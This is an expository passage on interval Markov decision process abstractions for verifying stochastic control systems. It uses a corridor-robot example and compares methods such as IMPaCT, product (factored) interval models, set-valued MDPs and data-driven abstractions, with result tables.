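In the 100-stage process, the intervals came from limited data. Intervals can also come from dividing a continuous system into cells, as with the robot in the first section, even if the analyst knows the dynamics exactly. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor 3 metres wide, with a ditch on each side. At each step, noise shifts the robot sideways by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 metre. An analyst divides the corridor's width into three 1-metre cells and treats each cell and each ditch as a state.

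### From starting points to intervals

The normal distribution gives the probability of landing in each cell or ditch from each exact position. For each destination, the analyst keeps the smallest and largest probabilities over all starting points in the cell. The table shows these two values for the middle cell, which runs from 1 to 2 metres.

| Starting point | Left ditch | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell | Right ditch | Either ditch |
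|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.159 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.136 | 0.023 | 0.181 |
| 1.5 m | 0.067 | 0.242 | 0.383 | 0.242 | 0.067 | 0.134 |
| 2.0 m | 0.023 | 0.136 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Interval model | 0.023 to 0.159 | 0.136 to 0.341 | 0.341 to 0.383 | 0.136 to 0.341 | 0.023 to 0.159 | 0.046 to 0.317 |

The starting point within a cell determines the whole row of probabilities, but the intervals don't preserve this link. Wooding and Lavaei (2024) note in *IMPaCT*, a paper about a program of that name for building interval models, that the interval for each destination may be computed from a different starting point. In the corridor, the adversary can place the robot at the left edge of the cell when computing the risk of the left ditch and at the right edge for the right ditch. This gives a probability of 0.317 of falling into a ditch, although no single starting point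 gives more than 0.181.

Treating both ditches as a single state removes this error, because the analyst then directly computes the range of the combined probability, 0.134 to 0.181. IMPaCT does the same for the probability of leaving the modelled region, computing it as one minus the probability of staying inside. This fully removes the error only for a single step. Over several steps, the three cells have different values, and the adversary can again combine starting points.

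### An error term that grows with the horizon

An older method picks one representative point in each cell, such as the centre, and uses its probabilities for the whole cell. The result is an ordinary MDP, and a separate formula limits the error. In the version that Wooding and Lavaei give, the probability for the real system differs from that of the MDP by at most

T × H × L × η

where T is the horizon, H is the largest rate at which the probability density of the next position changes with the starting point, L is the size of the state space, and η is the largest distance between a point and its representative. In the corridor, H is 0.242, L is 3 and η is 0.5, so every step adds 0.363 to the error term.

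The table gives the probability that the robot stays out of the ditches. The interval bounds treat both ditches as one state and hold for every starting point in the middle cell.

| Steps | True probability from 1.5 m | Interval bounds | Ordinary MDP | Error term for the MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.819 to 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.517 to 0.728 | 0.663 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.117 to 0.430 | 0.287 | 1.81 |
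| 10 | 0.070 | 0.010 to 0.179 | 0.071 | 3.63 |

The ordinary MDP is almost exact here, but its error term is so large that the guarantee is vacuous from the second step on. The formula adds every step's error at full weight, even though after ten steps the robot is almost certainly in a ditch, where further errors have no effect. The interval recursion gives later errors less weight, so its bounds widen at first and then close, as they did for the failing machine.

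Smaller cells reduce the error term, but cell width has to shrink in inverse proportion to the horizon to keep that term constant. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 109 cells for ten steps and 1,089 for a hundred. In several dimensions, every axis has to be divided this way, and the total number of cells is the product of the numbers along each axis.

Without a time limit, the error term is infinite. Suppose that at each step the robot first reaches the end of the corridor with probability 0.3 and otherwise drifts sideways as before. From 1.5 metres, it reaches the end without falling into a ditch with probability 0.689. The three-cell interval model bounds this probability between 0.605 and 0.741, however long the run. Wooding and Lavaei give this as the reason for using interval models with unlimited horizons. Building an interval model takes more computation, since the program must solve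 two optimisation problems for every pair of cells and every action. IMPaCT saves some of this work by computing the upper end of each interval first, because if the upper end is 0, the lower end is 0 too.

The interval bounds on staying out of the ditches are still far too wide. From anywhere in the middle cell, the true probability of surviving ten steps is between 0.065 and 0.070, but the bounds are 0.010 and 0.179. To reach the lower bound, the adversary puts the robot at the edge nearest the ditch every time it enters an outer cell. A time-varying adversary suits merged states, but in the real system the robot's position within a cell depends on noise, and the robot rarely lands at the worst point every time. Thinner cells help because they give the adversary a smaller range of positions to choose from.

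### Staying safe forever

The robot in the corridor eventually falls into a ditch, whatever model the analyst uses. Even from the centre, the safest position, it leaves the corridor with probability 0.134 at each step, so its probability of surviving T steps is at most 0.866ᵀ. This is 0.24 for ten steps and below 0.001 for fifty.

The same argument applies to any system with unbounded noise, such as normally distributed noise, that has to stay in a bounded region. If the controller can only move the system a limited distance per step, the probability of leaving the region at each step is at least some *e* > 0. The probability of staying inside for T steps is then at most (1 − *e*)ᵀ, which tends to 0 as T grows. The exception is a system with a safe region it never leaves, like the earlier machine that shuts down after finishing its job. The problem also disappears if the task ends at a target,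 because the system only has to stay safe until it arrives.

A probability of 0 over an unlimited horizon is a poor guide to practical safety. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres and a controller returns the robot to the centre before every step. The robot then reaches a ditch only if the noise shifts it by at least six standard deviations, which has probability 2 × 10⁻⁹ per step. It survives a million steps with probability 0.998, but its probability of staying safe forever is 0. For such systems, it is more useful to compute the probability of staying safe over a long but finite horizon.

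Wooding and Lavaei report that the bounds on safety over an infinite horizon are commonly trivial, either both 0 or 0 and 1. Both go to 0 if the lower end of the probability of leaving is positive in every cell, as in the corridor. If that lower end is 0 in some cell where the adversary can keep the system, the upper bound stays at 1, for the same reason that the docking robot's lower bound stayed at 0.

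### Two coordinates that must agree

Most systems have more than one dimension, and the intervals can then lose another relationship between transition probabilities. Suppose a system has two coordinates that independently go high or low. The first goes high with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*, where *a* and *b* each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The system reaches the target if the coordinates agree, and otherwise it tries again. Each attempt succeeds with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

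This expression is linear in *a* for a fixed *b*, and linear in *b* for a fixed *a*, so its minimum and maximum occur at the ends of the two ranges. If *a* = *b* = 0.6, it equals 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, it equals 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48.

An interval model instead has four joint outcomes (both high, both low, and two mixed), each with a probability between 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. To make agreement unlikely, the adversary gives the two agreeing outcomes 0.16 each and the two mixed outcomes 0.34 each, so the system succeeds with probability 0.32. Swapping these values raises the success probability to 0.68. Independent coordinates can't produce either distribution. If the two agreeing outcomes are equally likely and the two mixed outcomes are equally likely, independence requires *a* = *b* = 0.5, which gives all four outcomes a probability of 0.25.

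A third set of distributions lies between these two. It keeps the ranges of *a* and *b*, but lets the adversary choose *b* after seeing the first coordinate. The adversary can set *b* to 0.4 if the first coordinate is high and to 0.6 if it is low, so that the coordinates agree with probability 0.4 in either case. With the opposite choices, they agree with probability 0.6.

| Set of distributions | One attempt | Within three attempts |
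|---|---|---|
| Products of the two ranges | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.859 to 0.889 |
| Second range reacts to the first outcome | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.784 to 0.936 |
| Intervals on the joint outcomes | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.686 to 0.967 |

The set whose second range depends on the first coordinate is a rectangular extension. Its two intermediate states are "first coordinate high" and "first coordinate low", each with its own copy of *b*. The order of the coordinates can matter, as in the earlier example with two coins that had to land the same way, so an analyst can try several orders and keep the highest lower bound.

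Even the products of the two ranges may allow pairs of *a* and *b* that no starting point in the cell produces, because each starting point determines both values. If *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 across the cell and *b* = 1 − *a*, the coordinates agree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), which lies between 0.48 and 0.50.

### Intervals for each coordinate

*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025) builds a model from such products, called an orthogonally decoupled interval MDP. For each grid cell, action and axis, the model stores the smallest and largest probability that the next position along that axis falls into each of the axis's segments, or outside the grid. The admissible distributions are the products of one distribution per axis. The noise must be independent across the axes given the starting point, which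 excludes systems where, for example, one gust pushes the robot sideways and forward at once.

Finding the exact worst case means minimising a sum of products of unknowns. Mathiesen and colleagues describe doing this exactly and efficiently as an open problem, and their algorithm instead solves the version in which later coordinates react to earlier ones. For every combination of outcomes on the other axes, it first applies the sorting rule to the last axis's intervals, which gives one value per combination. It then uses these values as the successors' values for the preceding axis, and repeats this until it has processed the first axis. In the example with two coordinates, it returns 0.40 to 0.60.

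This is never worse than multiplying the ranges and running the ordinary interval recursion. Every joint probability the adversary can produce is a product of one number from each axis's interval, so it lies between the product of the lower ends and the product of the upper ends, which is the range the interval model allows.

The product model's main advantage is that it uses less memory. An interval MDP with |S| cells and |A| actions needs up to 2|S|²|A| numbers, because every cell can lead to every other. With *n* axes and *k* segments on each, the product model needs 2|S||A|*nk*. A seven-dimensional system with eight segments per axis has about 2.1 million cells. The interval model would take 70 terabytes for this system, while the product model took 2.3 gigabytes.

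The savings in time are much smaller because the recursion still has to consider every combination of outcomes. For seven axes with nine outcomes each (eight segments and the outside), this can mean almost 600,000 sorting problems for one cell at one step. The sorting is faster, though, because each list has only nine entries.

Some systems switch at random between several modes, which makes the coordinates dependent even if they are independent within each mode. For these systems, Mathiesen and colleagues build one product model per mode. The adversary also chooses the mode probabilities from a set of intervals.

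### Results up to seven dimensions

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their model with IMPaCT and with an earlier interval method by Adams and coauthors, which multiplies the ranges of the coordinates. All methods used the same grids and a horizon of ten steps. The table shows the lower bound on the probability of success, averaged over all cells, and the total time to build the model and run the recursion.

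| System | Dimensions | Product model | Adams and coauthors | IMPaCT | Time, product model | Time, Adams and coauthors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 2 | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.3 s | 14 s |
| Robot reaching a goal | 2 | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.8 s | 13 s |
| Car with learned dynamics | 3 | 0.362 | 0.216 | not applicable | 33 s | 368 s |
| Building climate control | 4 | 0.263 | 0.090 | 0.174 | 0.3 s | 8 s |
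| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.004 | 0.000 | not applicable | 787 s | 42,330 s |
| Linear system | 6 | 0.958 | out of memory | out of memory | 369 s | |
| Linear system | 7 | 0.952 | over 24 hours | out of memory | 13,970 s | |

The product model gave a lower bound at least as high as that of Adams and coauthors in every cell of every system that both could handle. The gains varied by system. For building climate control, the lower bound rose by 17 percentage points on average, but the gap between the lower and upper bounds still averaged 0.73, so the bounds settle few questions. IMPaCT did slightly better on the robot that has to reach a goal. It minimises each joint probability over the whole cell, whereas the method of Adams and coauthors minimises each coordinate's range separately.

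All the methods give almost vacuous bounds for the pole on a cart. The average gap was 0.76 for the product model and 0.72 for the interval model. The recursion took 551 seconds for the product model and 4 seconds for the interval model. The product model was faster overall only because building the interval model took almost twelve hours.

The results for six and seven dimensions show that the method can handle models of that size, but the system is an easy one. Every coordinate shrinks towards 0 at each step, and the system must stay within 1 of the origin on each axis. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.1. A rough calculation suggests that, with this variance, a system starting in the centre would leave the safe region within ten steps more often than not, so a lower bound of 0.95 would be impossible. The experiment presumably used 0.1 as the standard deviation. In that case, the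 system almost never leaves unless it starts near the boundary, and the remaining 5 per cent comes mostly from the outermost cells.

### Compared with an ordinary MDP

Mathiesen and colleagues also compared the product model with SySCoRe, a program that builds an ordinary MDP and bounds the error with a more refined argument than the formula with T × H × L × η. They used the parking problem because SySCoRe can only grid two dimensions. The table shows the average gap between the lower and upper bounds at 100 steps.

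| Cells | Gap, SySCoRe | Gap, product model | Memory, SySCoRe | Memory, product model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.265 | 0.020 | 0.8 MB | 36 MB |
| 10,000 | 0.157 | 0.011 | 3.2 MB | 280 MB |
| 90,000 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 29 MB | 7,459 MB |
| 360,000 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 115 MB | 59,499 MB |

With the same number of cells, the product model's gap is much smaller than SySCoRe's. With the same amount of memory, its advantage is smaller and reverses as memory grows. At around 30 megabytes, the product model's gap is 0.020 and SySCoRe's is 0.029, but SySCoRe's falls to 0.006 at 115 megabytes, while the product model's is still 0.011 at 280. Mathiesen and colleagues expect their model to do better in higher dimensions because it needs fewer segments per axis, but the two-dimensional comparison cannot test this.

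The product model's gap first grew with the horizon until it was slightly larger than SySCoRe's, then shrank as the car either parked or entered a forbidden area.

### Bounds on groups of cells

Intervals for individual cells can also miss a guarantee about a group of cells. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which the range of the noise is divided into five pieces, each with probability 1/5. Noise from the topmost piece always takes the system from one particular cell to one of two others, depending on where in the cell it starts. Neither of the two is guaranteed any probability on its own, so the intervals let the adversary assign 0 to both, although in the real system they together receive at least 1/5.

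One remedy is to add bounds on the total probability of chosen groups of cells, but each step of the recursion then requires a general linear program. Gracia and Lahijanian also propose a set-valued MDP, in which each piece of noise keeps its exact probability and the adversary only picks among the cells that piece can reach. This method needs no linear programming, and they prove that its bounds are at least as tight as those from any choice of groups, given the same division of space and noise.

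The set-valued model doesn't restore the link to the starting point, because the adversary picks the destination after the noise is drawn. In the corridor, any shift of more than 1 metre can take the robot from some point of the middle cell into a ditch. The upper bound on the probability of falling into a ditch at the first step is therefore 0.317, however finely the analyst divides the noise. The direct calculation for both ditches together gives 0.181.

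### Product models learned from data

The methods so far require known dynamics. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds product models, called factored interval MDPs, from observed transitions instead. The method assumes that the noise is independent across coordinates and that the Lipschitz constant is known. This constant limits how much the next position can change per unit change in the current one.

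Each observation records where the system started and where it landed. The Lipschitz constant limits how far the landing point could move if the system had started elsewhere in the same cell under the same noise. The program therefore widens the landing point into a box that contains the landing points for every start in the cell. For each segment of each axis, it calculates the share of boxes that lie entirely inside the segment and the share that touch it. These shares give the lower and upper ends of the interval, respectively, with a margin for sampling error.

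If the Lipschitz constant is 1, as in the corridor, a box is at least as wide as the cell, so it practically never fits inside a segment of the same width, and the lower end of the probability interval is 0. Smaller cells don't help because the ratio of box width to cell width stays the same. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also traces zeros in such intervals to this widening. The upper ends still limit the adversary, since probability that cannot go to distant segments has to go to near ones.

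Nazeri and colleagues compared the product model with an interval MDP built from the same data, with 95 per cent confidence that the whole model is valid. The table gives the certified lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal from one starting position.

| System | Dimensions | Observations per cell and action | Interval MDP | Product model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.494 |
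| Pendulum | 2 | 25,000 | 0.893 | 0.908 |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.268 |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 25,000 | 0.861 | 0.922 |
| Robot on a plane | 4 | 1,000 | out of memory | 0.502 |
| Robot on a plane | 4 | 25,000 | out of memory | 0.868 |

The product model helps most when data are scarce, partly because it has fewer probabilities to estimate, so each can use a larger part of the permitted error. By Nazeri and colleagues' formula, this saves about 23 per cent of the observations for the unicycle, which seems too little to explain a rise from 0.001 to 0.268. The way boxes are counted probably matters more. In the interval MDP, a box counts towards the lower end of a cell's probability interval only if it fits inside the cell along every axis at once, whereas the product model checks one axis at a time.

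The amount of data, all of it simulated, is still very large. The robot on a plane has 810,000 cells and nine actions, so 1,000 observations of each cell-action pair come to 7.3 billion transitions, and 25,000 come to 182 billion.

Finite data also cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the upper end of every probability interval is positive. At every step, the adversary can move the system from any cell to any other, including out of the safe region, with at least some small probability. The lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever is therefore 0 for every system, even one whose noise is bounded and which never leaves the safe region. Nazeri and colleagues provide a check that detects such trivial questions before the program builds the model.
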